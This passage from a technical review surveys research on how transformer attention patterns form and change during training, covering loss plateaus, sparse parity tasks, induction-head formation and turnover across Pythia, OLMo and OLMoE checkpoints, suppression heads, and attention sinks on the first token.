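At s = 0.1, w is about 0.1 but x is only 0.005. Each then speeds up the other, and the loss drops sharply after a long plateau. Zucchet and colleagues estimate the length of the plateau as

(√d T / 2) ln(ε √d T),

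where ε sets how far the loss must fall before the plateau counts as over. With d = 64 and ε = 0.8, doubling the sequence from 512 to 1,024 tokens makes the plateau about 2.2 times as long. Repeating the relevant token B times in the sequence shortens it by a factor of about B, because uniform attention then already gives the relevant content B times as much weight.

In two-layer transformers trained with Adam, the plateau grew more slowly with length T than in the toy model, as T to the power 0.80, and depended more strongly on d. The formula therefore gives the right direction for both effects in a real transformer, but not the number of steps.

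The attention map can improve while the loss stays flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer, one-head model on a moving-sum task. The model reads 16 numbers, copies the first, and then outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. For each sum, the correct map puts weight only on the two inputs being added. They scored the map by the share of attention, in absolute value, on the correct positions. Attention spread evenly over the visible tokens would score about 0.08 in the output rows.

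The score rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. Much of the rise came before the loss dropped. Between steps 50 and 150, the score rose noticeably while the loss barely moved. During the loss plateau, the model had learned only to copy the first number, the easy part of the task. It otherwise tended to output the same number repeatedly, and the internal vectors at different output positions were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95.

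Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention map during training to test whether it caused the delay. When they multiplied the attention at the correct positions by 10 from the first step, the model learned faster and the similarity peaked at only about 0.6. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau much longer. They also gave a new model a trained model's embeddings and query and key weights, so it had the correct map from the start. The remaining layers then learned quickly, without a significant plateau. Starting with the trained feed-forward network, or with the trained embeddings alone, did not remove the plateau.

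These experiments are good evidence that the attention map was the bottleneck in this task. The multiplication is a less clean test than the transplant, because the main model used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Its attention weights do not have to sum to 1, so multiplying some of them by 10 strengthens the correct signal without weakening anything else. A softmax version also had a longer plateau.

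Gopalani and Hu found abrupt learning in seven tasks, including addition, sorting numbers into a given order and counting repeated elements. The plateau was very short for copying or reversing a sequence, where each output depends on a single input.

### Sparse patterns at random times

In the moving sum, the loss drops once. It can drop several times in a task with several independent parts, and Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that the timing of these drops depends on the random seed. Their model reads 16 random bits and outputs 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Each output depends on the same three inputs throughout training, so the correct attention map is fixed, with three marked entries in each row.

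A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this table row by row, and the loss dropped suddenly with each row. In one example, the entropy of two heads fell sharply between steps 2,500 and 3,000 as their attention maps went from roughly uniform to the correct pattern for a single row. With other seeds, the model learned the rows in a different order and at different times. Baherwani and colleagues averaged the maps over many inputs before calculating entropy, which is harmless here because the correct positions never change.

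The task was much harder when each output depended on eight of the 16 bits, and the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions, training converged in under 1,000 steps. The bonus also sped up training on a second task, where each cell in a row of 512 depended on a small window of cells in the previous row. The plateau grew with row length when there was no bonus, but lasted about 100 steps at any length when there was one.

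Parity helps to explain why the eight-bit task is difficult. If one of the eight relevant bits is missing, the other seven give no information about the answer, so no link to a single bit can guide attention. A model could solve the task easily if each output depended on all 16 bits, because attention spread evenly over the inputs gives the number of ones. This fits the results for 32 bits, where models almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them.

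Adding heads helped up to a point in both tasks, even when the model's total width stayed the same and each head became smaller. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, much as each random start does in Snell and colleagues' copying task. Adding layers did not help with parity, and models with eight or 12 layers could not solve the three-bit version in 10,000 steps.

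The dependence on the seed also appeared in Pythia language models, which have ten training runs available for each size. Some of the smaller models never learned to complete a repeated string of numbers, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention maps of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that solved a task and put them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model already had much of what it needed besides those attention maps.

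### Heads that compete and then divide the work

A model's heads do not always learn independently. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) used data from a Markov chain in which each token depended on the previous 12. These formed three groups of four positions, and the most recent group had the most influence. A one-layer model with three heads could solve the task by using one head for each group, but all the heads began with the same pattern.

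At step 0, all three heads attended uniformly. By step 60, they all attended mostly to the most influential group, with some weight left on the second. One head had moved to the second group by step 300, and by step 1,000 each head had its own group. Yüksel and colleagues call the first phase competitive and the second cooperative, because the remaining heads adjust to make up for the one that leaves.

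A reader could easily take this sequence to mean that attention spreads out. If each head divides all its weight equally among the four positions of its group, the entropies, in nats, are as follows.

| Step | What the heads attend to | Entropy of each head | Entropy of the heads' average map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | All three on group 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 300 | Two on group 1, one on group 2 | 1.39 | 2.02 |
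| 1,000 | One on each group | 1.39 | 2.48 |

The attention map averaged over heads spreads from four positions to 12, but no individual head has become more diffuse. A study that averaged heads and began at step 60 would report that attention starts sharp and becomes diffuse, even though the model was getting better at its task and all its heads were still selective.

The heads can separate only if they start out different. Yüksel and colleagues varied the scale of the initial attention weights in a simplified model and found that smaller scales slowed learning. At a scale of zero, all heads received identical updates and the model learned only the first pattern. When all three groups were equally influential, random differences decided which pattern the model learned first, and it then learned the other two together. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*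 (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that random initialisation determines which circuit the model ends up with when a task has several solutions.

With less training data, models went through fewer stages. A model trained on 600 sequences concentrated on the first two groups and gave very little weight to the third, even after it began to overfit. Its attention stayed on the patterns it had learned and did not spread over irrelevant positions.

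Yüksel and colleagues also compared the model with others that could see only the last four, eight or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions approached those of each restricted model in turn. They conclude that the full model learned each attention pattern together with the function applied to the positions it attended to. Output weights may therefore learn before attention within a stage, but the model does not finish learning all its output weights before attention begins to change.

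### A jump as the training set grows

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on different numbers of examples, P. The task was to output the preceding token at every position, which is the first half of what an induction circuit does. Softmax attention was uniform in models trained on few examples. At about 300 examples, it changed abruptly to the copying pattern, and the loss dropped too. By 800 examples, the pattern was sharp.

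The theory describes the map as a mixture. In a text of L tokens, a share m of the weight goes to the preceding token, and the remaining 1 − m is spread evenly over all L. The preceding token's lead in attention score must then be

ln[(1 + (L − 1)m) / (1 − m)].

For L = 25, this lead is about 3.3 when m = 0.5 and 5.4 when m = 0.9. The theory balances how well a map fits the data against a penalty proportional to the square of the lead, since larger leads need larger weights. Close to the even map, the lead grows quickly with m, so a small move towards copying increases the penalty more than it improves the fit. Further away, the lead grows only logarithmically and copying becomes worthwhile. This creates two separate optima, one near the even map and one near copying. As P grows, the optimum near copying becomes the better one and the preferred map changes abruptly.

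The required number of examples grows roughly as L ln²L, so doubling the text from 25 to 50 tokens roughly triples it. Models trained with Adam closely matched the theory, as did models whose weights Lavie and colleagues drew by Bayesian sampling, a method that favours small weights that fit the data. Linear attention instead first began to average the whole text evenly, then moved gradually towards copying as the number of examples increased.

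The jump appears between models trained on different amounts of data, so it doesn't show that attention changes abruptly within a single training run. A run with 800 examples could move smoothly from an even attention map to a copying one over many steps. Lavie and colleagues argue that softmax attention shows no sign of the jump beforehand, but "beforehand" here also means in models trained on slightly less data, not at earlier checkpoints of the same model. Gopalani and Hu measured gradual hidden progress over training steps, and mainly with linear attention, so the two findings are compatible.

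### Does correct attention later spread out?

None of the tasks described so far shows a correct attention map that later becomes diffuse. In the moving sum, the score for correct attention only rises. In the Markov-chain task, a head that leaves one correct group moves to another. Late in training, Bietti and colleagues saw a slight decline in their measures of what the output and feed-forward matrices had stored, but they suspect the model had found a better way to combine the two. In the focus-dilution cycle of Chen and colleagues, attention does become more spread out on small artificial data, but the earlier focus is on a frequent token rather than the correct one.

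The closest thing to a counterexample is a task with two valid solutions. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models on pairs of handwritten characters and labels. Each sequence contained two pairs, followed by a new example of one of the two characters, which the model had to label. One solution was to find the matching character and copy the label beside it. The other was to memorise each character's label, which never changed during training, and look for that label in the sequence.

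The models first learned to match characters, then gradually replaced this strategy with the second one. During the change, first-layer heads that had attended to the preceding token began to attend to their own position. The second-layer heads computed attention in almost the same way as before, but their inputs had changed, so they now attended to the memorised label. When Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in a test sequence, the second layer attended to the label beside the matching character early in training and to the other label later.

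Attention was therefore redirected, and a measure of spread could easily fail to show the change. Both strategies select the same label on ordinary training sequences, so even a score for correct attention in the second layer could fail to show it. Swapped labels were needed to tell the strategies apart. The matching strategy also persisted when the question used the same example of the character as the sequence, rather than a different example.

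Seeing this kind of change required longer training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, repeated an earlier experiment that had ended after 500,000 steps, before the ability to learn from the sequence peaked. They ran most of their models for up to 50 million steps, and the ability then disappeared while the training loss kept falling. Penalising large weights reduced the decline and may have prevented it. Many experiments with a known correct map last only a few thousand steps, so they could have ended too early to show a similar change.

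The tasks could also hide later changes in attention patterns. Most of them have only one useful pattern, and once a model has found it, attending elsewhere does little to reduce the loss. A one-layer model also has no heads in later layers that could take over an earlier head's function and allow that head to change. In a language model, several heads and the feed-forward layers can often contribute to the same prediction.

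Scores for correct attention usually cover only the positions where the model has to give an answer, but text also contains many positions where the earlier words are of little help. Varre and colleagues included such positions in a two-layer induction task and measured how much weight the heads gave to the start-of-sequence token from there. The format of the task affected how readily heads formed attention sinks at these positions. A head can thus attend correctly when earlier tokens are useful and follow a quite different pattern otherwise.

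In larger models trained on text, some heads do lose a correct pattern. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that some of the strongest early induction heads in language models with about a billion parameters no longer behaved as induction heads at the end of training, while other heads had developed the induction pattern.

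## Language models measured at successive checkpoints

Ordinary text has no known correct attention map, but researchers can run the same text through many checkpoints of one language model and compare the maps. The public Pythia models, which range up to 12 billion parameters, are well suited to this because each has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so a full run covers about 300 billion.

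OLMo and OLMoE are two other open model families with public checkpoints. The versions discussed below were trained for much longer, on roughly 3 and 5 trillion tokens respectively, but their first checkpoints come later, after 2 billion tokens for OLMo and 20 billion for OLMoE. A Pythia model's attention has already changed a great deal by 2 billion tokens, which it reaches at about step 950.

### The sudden appearance of induction heads

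The study of attention across checkpoints largely goes back to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which described induction heads. These heads let a model continue a repeated sequence.

Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads appear abruptly, early in training. At the same point, the models suddenly improved at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones, called in-context learning, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change. Tigges and colleagues (2024) later found that induction heads form in Pythia after 2 to 5 billion tokens of training, or roughly steps 1,000 to 2,400.

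This finding left open what attention looks like before the change and whether the heads that form during it keep their patterns until the end of training.

### From even to selective attention

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) examines 19 checkpoints each of Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. It groups tokens by type, so that every occurrence of "October" counts as the same type, and measures the average attention each head gives to each type.

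Before training, a head's attention varied by a factor of only about 1.5 across types, as expected from random weights. The total attention a type received rose with how often it occurred and depended on little else. By the end of training, attention varied by a factor of more than 20.

Up to step 128, the average attention between types stayed almost the same, although the loss fell by more than three nats. Attention then reorganised quickly until induction heads had formed, most strongly in the larger models. After that, the overall pattern was fairly stable, but heads continued to become more selective.

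Adler and colleagues also tested whether the early attention maps contributed anything specific to a given text. They replaced each head's output with a prediction based on average attention and average token vectors, which uses the tokens present but ignores their order. Until about step 100, this changed the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat. The replacement covered the 1,000 most common token types, which make up 65% of positions, and extending it to 4,000 types did not change the conclusion. At this stage, a reader can therefore learn almost nothing about how the model processes a particular sentence from the attention map for that sentence.

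After step 128, the replacement harmed the models' performance more and more until the end of training. However, the average distance between the heads' actual and predicted outputs levelled off in the smallest model and declined from a mid-training peak in the two larger ones. The models came to depend more on context-specific attention even as the typical head became slightly more predictable.

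A theory by Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, helps to explain why attention lags behind the rest of the model. They analyse a transformer without feed-forward layers that starts from very small random weights. Let t be the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. While t is small, the leading terms of the weights grow in proportion to

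- t for the output matrix
- t²/2 for the value matrices
- t⁴/8 for the query-key matrices.

At t = 0.03, these factors are 0.03, 0.00045 and 0.0000001. The output matrix first learns which tokens tend to follow which. The value matrices then build on these links, and the query-key matrices build on both. The theory assumes plain gradient descent, so under Adam it is a better guide to the order of events than to their timing. This order agrees with the small-scale experiments in which word links or output weights developed before attention.

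Adler and colleagues measured how uniformly heads attend across token types, and by this measure some heads barely moved from their near-uniform start. A head that always attends to the first position, whatever token is there, could appear unselective by this measure even though its attention maps are very concentrated. The factor of 20 therefore shows that heads learned to prefer some types of token over others, which is not quite the same as a fall in entropy.

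Step 128 comes less than 0.1% of the way through a Pythia run. A study that starts at step 1,000 misses the period of nearly even attention, and no public OLMoE checkpoint is likely to show it.

### Entropy in different layers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Growing Transformer*, trained a 573-million-parameter model from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of web text and tracked the normalised entropy of the last token's attention in every head. Entropy generally fell during training, but heads within a layer increasingly differed from one another.

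In deep layers, the variance in entropy between heads rose quickly and then declined, while in shallow layers it increased steadily throughout the run. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that deep layers specialise first and shallow layers mature more slowly. The variance supports only part of that interpretation, because two heads can have the same entropy and attend to different tokens. A decline in variance could mean that the heads' functions have settled, or only that the heads now concentrate their attention to a more similar degree.

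They also examined a finished model, Qwen3-0.6B. Heads with consistently low entropy mostly behaved as attention sinks or focused on nearby tokens, while those with high entropy spread their attention selectively over relevant tokens across the text. Disabling the high-entropy heads hurt performance the most. Heads whose attention remains fairly diffuse to the end of training may therefore be among the more useful ones.

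### Attention while a model learns grammar

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked at a shorter period in more detail. They trained small language models for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. At each checkpoint, they tested the model on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". The model passed a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

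Most of the analysis concerns a model with 60 million parameters and 64 heads. It reached 80% accuracy on each of five grammatical rules, tested on phrases absent from its training text, after a median of 600 to 1,100 steps depending on the rule. Muckatira and colleagues compared attention at that point with step 100. They measured the attention weight from the word that decides whether the sentence is grammatical to the earlier word it depends on, here from the verb to "Paula".

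A few heads changed a lot. In one head, the attention weight from a noun to its determiner, as in "this sketch", rose by about 0.8. In the example above, the verb's attention to the subject rose by at most 0.35, in a different head in a later layer, and fell in roughly 50 of the 64 heads.

Those heads were not necessarily losing information about grammar. The verb in "Paula references Robert" can attend to only two or three tokens, so a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the subject half or a third of the weight. When such a head specialises in something else, the subject's share goes down. The average attention to the subject across all heads could therefore fall while the model is learning to use the subject.

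Attention entropy fluctuated early in training, then often levelled off or declined once the model had learned the rule. Muckatira and colleagues describe the change as a local reorganisation that differs from rule to rule, rather than a general shift towards concentrated attention. They did not remove the heads to test their effect, so the timing only suggests that these heads contributed to learning the rule.

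The experiment also provides evidence about what determines when attention changes. Adler and colleagues found that the change began after the same number of tokens in all three Pythia models, and took this to indicate that the amount of data matters more than model size. But the Pythia models also use the same number of tokens per step, so the number of updates would explain the result equally well. The grammar models had processed only about 200 million tokens by the end of their 2,000 steps, fewer than Pythia had processed by step 128, when its attention had hardly changed. The number of tokens alone evidently does not determine when the change begins.

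### Very long training on a cycle of languages

The clearest case of attention spreading out late in training comes from Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle up to 48 times. To test whether the models gradually lost the ability to learn something new, they briefly trained a copy of each one on Vietnamese.

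At the end of every cycle, they measured each head's mean entropy on Russian text, using only positions with at least 256 tokens to attend to. The maximum possible mean was 6.92 nats. They called a head lazy if its mean entropy was above 90% of that maximum (about 510 effective tokens) and collapsed if it was below 10% (about 2 effective tokens).

Different models developed in different directions:

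| Model size, without embeddings | Layer | Change over the cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | First | Increasingly collapsed |
| 53 million | Ninth | Collapsed for several cycles, then recovered |
| 106 million | Eleventh | Became nearly uniform after the first few cycles |

In the 106-million-parameter model, attention across a whole layer went from more selective to nearly even. That layer fits the description "sharp early, diffuse late", but the first layer of the smallest model changed in the opposite direction. The share of collapsed heads rose in the 53-million-parameter model and fell in the largest of the three.

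All three models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, but neither kind of head accounted for the decline. Near-uniform heads became more common before the decline in the 106-million-parameter model and after it in the 12-million-parameter model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Their training procedure may also contribute, because it resets the optimiser for every language and keeps the learning rate constant after each warm-up. Ordinary pretraining usually lowers it towards the end. The results show that heads can become diffuse after long training, but not how often this happens in a normal run.

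### Induction heads and first-token heads

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Yongzhong Xu, June 2026) examines when induction heads and heads that use the first token as an attention sink form during training. Entropy doesn't distinguish these two kinds of head. The paper covers Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each have about a billion active parameters, at up to ten checkpoints per model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has 64 feed-forward networks and uses eight of them for each token.

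The test text consists of 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens, each containing a token pair A B and a later repeat of A. Xu measured attention from the second A to several targets, including B, the first token of the sequence, the preceding token and the earlier A. A head's selectivity for a target is the attention weight on it divided by the average weight on other positions. A head counts as an induction head if its selectivity for B is at least 50, and as a first-token head if the first token is its strongest target with a selectivity of at least 30.

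A head can meet these thresholds and still give most of its attention to other tokens. With 256 tokens to attend to, a head needs to put about 16% of its attention weight on the target to reach a selectivity of 50, and about 11% to reach 30.

The table shows how many billions of tokens each model had processed at the first checkpoint that reached each milestone.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
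|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| 10% of heads are first-token heads | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 50% of heads are first-token heads | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| 70% of heads are first-token heads | Not reached | 264 | 1,677 |
| Share of first-token heads at the end | 57.8% | 80.9% | 75.8% |

In OLMo, induction heads were present after 23 billion training tokens, but first-token heads did not make up half of all heads until 264 billion, more than 11 times as many. In OLMoE, reaching that half took 21 times as many tokens as forming induction heads. Xu concludes that the formation of induction heads and the spread of first-token attention are separate events, at least in these two models.

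The size of the gap depends heavily on the milestones, because three induction heads is an early stage, while half of all heads attending mainly to the first token is a late one. If the milestone for first-token attention is 10% of heads instead, the gap in OLMoE shrinks to a factor of about two. In that model, 3.5% of heads already attended mainly to the first token at 20 billion tokens, the earliest checkpoint available. The order is much clearer in OLMo, where the share was still zero at 52 billion tokens and only 7.4% at 117 billion. In Pythia, both kinds of head first appear at the 6-billion-token checkpoint. The previous checkpoint in the sample was at about 1 billion tokens, so either kind could have come first.

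First-token attention also spread at different speeds. In OLMo, the share of heads showing it jumped from 7.4% to 70.3% between two neighbouring checkpoints, while in Pythia and OLMoE it rose gradually. The two OLMo checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, so the rise between them could also have been fairly gradual. The three models differ in several ways besides architecture, and each is a single training run, so the comparison can't show why the patterns of increase differ.

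In all three models, the first two layers contained no first-token heads at any checkpoint. Such heads tended to appear in the middle of the network and spread outwards. In OLMoE, the third layer had none until roughly halfway through training. An average over all layers would therefore combine layers where first-token attention is nearly universal with layers where it never develops.

The random test text probably affects these percentages. Nearly all its tokens are filler, unrelated to each other, so most heads have nothing useful to attend to, and some might attend to the first token less often in real sentences. Xu leaves open whether the dates would be the same on natural text.

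### Which induction heads survive

The number of induction heads reaches its final level of three to six early in training, but the set of heads changes after that. Xu found the first checkpoint at which any heads passed the induction test and compared those heads with the ones that passed at the end. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one, was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu changed the selectivity threshold.

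In OLMo, the low figure was due to heads that became induction heads later, since all the early ones remained induction heads. In the other two models, some heads became induction heads later and others stopped being induction heads. The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE had selectivities of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. One Pythia head fell from 164 to around the threshold of 50, while another rose from below the threshold to 113. First-token heads never lost their pattern, and their number only grew, from 7 to 63 in Pythia and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE.

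A head that no longer looks like an induction head may still help the model complete repeated sequences. To test this, Xu set the output of selected heads to zero, measured the change in accuracy on the same task, and compared it with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Final attention pattern | Change in accuracy when they formed | Change in accuracy at the end |
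|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three fading induction heads | First token | −10.2 points | +0.3 points |
| OLMoE: all fading induction heads | Mixed | −10.3 points | −4.0 points |
| OLMoE: one of these heads | Earlier copy of the current token | Not tested alone | −3.1 points |
| OLMoE: another of these heads | First token | Not tested alone | −0.3 points |
| OLMoE: a head that never passed the induction test | Earlier copy of the current token | Not tested | −3.2 points |

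The fading heads that shifted their attention to the first token no longer contributed to the task. The OLMoE head that shifted to the earlier copy of the current token still contributed, although its selectivity for induction was only 1. In a sequence with "A B" and a later "A", this head used to attend from the later "A" to the "B", and now attended to the earlier "A". Finding the earlier "A" is one of the steps in the induction mechanism, so the head had switched to a different step of the same mechanism.

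On a heat map, this change would appear as a shift of one column. Entropy might stay the same, and the distance measures might change by no more than one position. Entropy could also stay the same when a head's attention moved to the first token, but in that case the head stopped contributing. Where a fading head attended was a much better guide to its later role than how concentrated its attention was.

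The removal test suits models early in training but may not show what the same heads do later. At the end of training, the models predicted the right token only about 4% to 5% of the time, so a three-point drop was most of their remaining accuracy. Accuracy must have been above 10% when the induction heads formed, because removing them then lowered it by ten points. The models had therefore become worse at continuing random sequences by the end of training, even though they had become better at modelling text. OLMoE is the only one of the three models in which fading heads began attending to earlier copies of the current token, so it is unclear how common this is.

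In one Pythia head that remained an induction head, selectivity was 1 up to 134 million tokens, meaning that B received no more attention than any other token. Selectivity fell to 0.2 at 536 million tokens, rose to 3.9 at 1.07 billion and reached 172 at 6.3 billion. The head's output changed earlier, between 134 and 536 million tokens, when its effective number of independent directions rose from 2.6 to 27. Adler and colleagues saw attention in other Pythia models begin to reorganise in the same period. The head was changing well before it passed the test for induction, so the date at which a head passes marks a late stage in its development.

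### A head whose weight falls as its effect grows

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) measured both attention and its effect on the output in the same heads. Their task uses unfinished sentences about two people, one of whom is named twice. After "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once.

Pythia models go through a stage in which they choose the repeated name more often than the correct one. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy in a choice between the two names fell to 32% at step 2,000, well below chance, while the loss on ordinary text kept falling. The same dip occurred in all nine further runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights. By the end of training, the models nearly always chose the correct name.

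During the dip, some heads copied the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin changed the information these heads received from the name's first mention, the heads began to promote the substituted name. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages from other sentences improved the model's preference for the correct answer. The heads' attention therefore carried information from the input but made the prediction worse. A reader could easily mistake such a head for a helpful one, because its attention map shows it attending to a name when the answer is a name.

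In the finished models, other heads lower the probability of the repeated name. For each model, Dahiya and Blondin selected the head whose replacement at the end of training weakened the correct preference most, then traced it back through earlier checkpoints. They recorded the head's attention weight from the last position to the second mention of the repeated name, and its direct contribution to that name's logit, the score from which the model calculates the name's probability. A negative contribution makes the name less likely.

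| Model and step | Attention to the repeated name | Direct contribution to its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million, step 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 160 million, step 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 160 million, step 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 160 million, step 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |
| 410 million, step 2,000 | 0.062 | −0.005 |
| 410 million, step 3,000 | 0.722 | −0.246 |
| 410 million, step 143,000 | 0.336 | −2.105 |

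In the 410-million-parameter model, attention to the repeated name jumped between steps 2,000 and 3,000. It later fell from 0.722 to 0.336, while the head's direct contribution became more than eight times as large. In the smaller model, attention also fell between steps 3,000 and 5,000 while the contribution more than tripled.

This is possible because a head's output depends on the values as well as the attention. If the whole contribution in the 410-million-parameter model came from the repeated name, its strength per unit of attention would rise by a factor of about 18, from 0.246/0.722 ≈ 0.34 at step 3,000 to 2.105/0.336 ≈ 6.3 at the end. Other tokens also contribute to the output, so the figure is approximate, but it shows how changes in the value and output weights can outweigh a large fall in attention.

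The output measurements suggest that this head did not peak in importance around step 3,000 and then partly lose its function, although someone with only the maps would probably conclude that it did. A single weight also doesn't show whether the head became more diffuse overall, since the lost attention could have spread over many tokens or moved to one other token.

The direct contribution is a descriptive measure that leaves out any effect passing through later layers, and Dahiya and Blondin do not treat it as proof that the head causes the behaviour. They tested causation separately by replacing the head's output with its average in the finished 410-million-parameter model. This lowered the correct name's lead over the repeated one from 3.09 to 1.34 logits. Accuracy remained at 90%, so other parts of the model also support the answer.

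They also copied the head's final weights into the model at step 2,000. The correct name went from 0.70 logits behind to 1.88 ahead, which is 68% of the total improvement by the end of training. Copying the weights of eight random heads instead produced only 11%. Multiplying the head's original output at step 2,000 by 16 left the model below chance, so the head was not yet performing a weak version of its later function.

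These interventions show that the mature head matters and that what it learned after step 2,000 is useful. They do not measure its causal effect at step 3,000, when its attention was near the highest recorded value. The only evidence that the head's influence grew while its attention fell is therefore the eightfold increase in its direct contribution, though an increase that large could support the claim even if the measurements contained considerable error.

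The head that takes on this function can differ between training runs. In two GPT-2 models trained with different random seeds, Dahiya and Blondin found the strongest suppressing head at different places in the same layer. In both runs, replacing the future suppressing head at step 1,500 made almost no difference, while replacing it at the end of training clearly weakened the correct answer. As with the induction heads in Xu's study, the function was easier to predict than which head would perform it.

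## Attention that settles on the first token

Some early induction heads in Pythia and OLMoE later shifted their attention to the first token and stopped helping with repeated sequences. Many heads in trained language models attend mainly to that token. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *From Attention to Activation* that it receives 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium. These heads' attention maps are concentrated but contain little information about the text, because nearly every text produces the same bright first column.

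### Somewhere to put unused weight

The softmax makes each row of attention weights sum to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant to its function. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the language model Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the preceding token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker, a special token placed before the text. In this head, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker the shortest, so attending to the marker barely changes a token's representation.

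*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require this arrangement. In the paper's task, a model reads a start marker followed by tokens with random content, one of which is a trigger. At the trigger, it must output the average of all tokens so far except the marker, and everywhere else it must output zero. If a single softmax layer does this with almost no error, it must put nearly all its attention weight on the start marker at non-trigger positions. Otherwise, the ordinary tokens' value vectors would have to be close to zero, and the model could not compute their average at the trigger. For a model with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position. ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to 1, can solve the task without a sink.

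The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its vector doesn't depend on the text that follows. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces this vector through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward networks add extremely large numbers to a few of its components. This happens for over 98% of the vocabulary in first position, but rarely for the same tokens later in a text. The model then rescales every vector to a standard length before the next attention layer. The few huge components dominate the result, so the attention layer receives almost the same vector whichever token comes first.

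*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in LLaMA3-8B, from about the second layer on, the first token's hidden state (its vector between layers) is much longer than those of other tokens, but its keys and values are much shorter. The first token still gets high attention scores because its key points in a similar direction to most queries. For example, a key half as long as another gets a score 4.5 times as high if its cosine similarity with the query is 0.9 and the other's is 0.1.

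Gu and colleagues also introduced a sink rate, the percentage of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, the sink rate was 99% on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. It fell to 0% when the input was a single token repeated. Identical tokens have identical hidden states in this model, so every copy has the properties of a first token, and the copies share the attention weight.

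### Three explanations

Gu and colleagues argue that the first token works as a learned bias. They trained models with about 60 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token and had a value vector of zero. The sink rate for the first token fell from 18% to 0%, while 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key. Validation loss hardly changed. When they instead gave the extra key a long, fixed value vector, the sink returned to the first token. Heads evidently benefit from a key that attracts weight and a value that adds little.

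The sum-to-1 rule is an important part of this. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each token, and the sink rate fell to 0.4%. When they made the sigmoid weights sum to 1, it rose to 30%. Kaul and colleagues kept the exponentials but added 1 to the denominator:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ))

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator is equivalent to adding an extra token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zeros. With this change, the first token's share of attention fell from 46% to 4%, and performance did not get worse.

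Barbero and colleagues explain sinks by their effect on the whole network. Repeated mixing between tokens can lead to rank collapse, and heads that attend to a sink mix less. To test this, they changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much more strongly to other tokens when they removed the start marker. However, this wider spread could be part of a general breakdown, because in a model they trained with a marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

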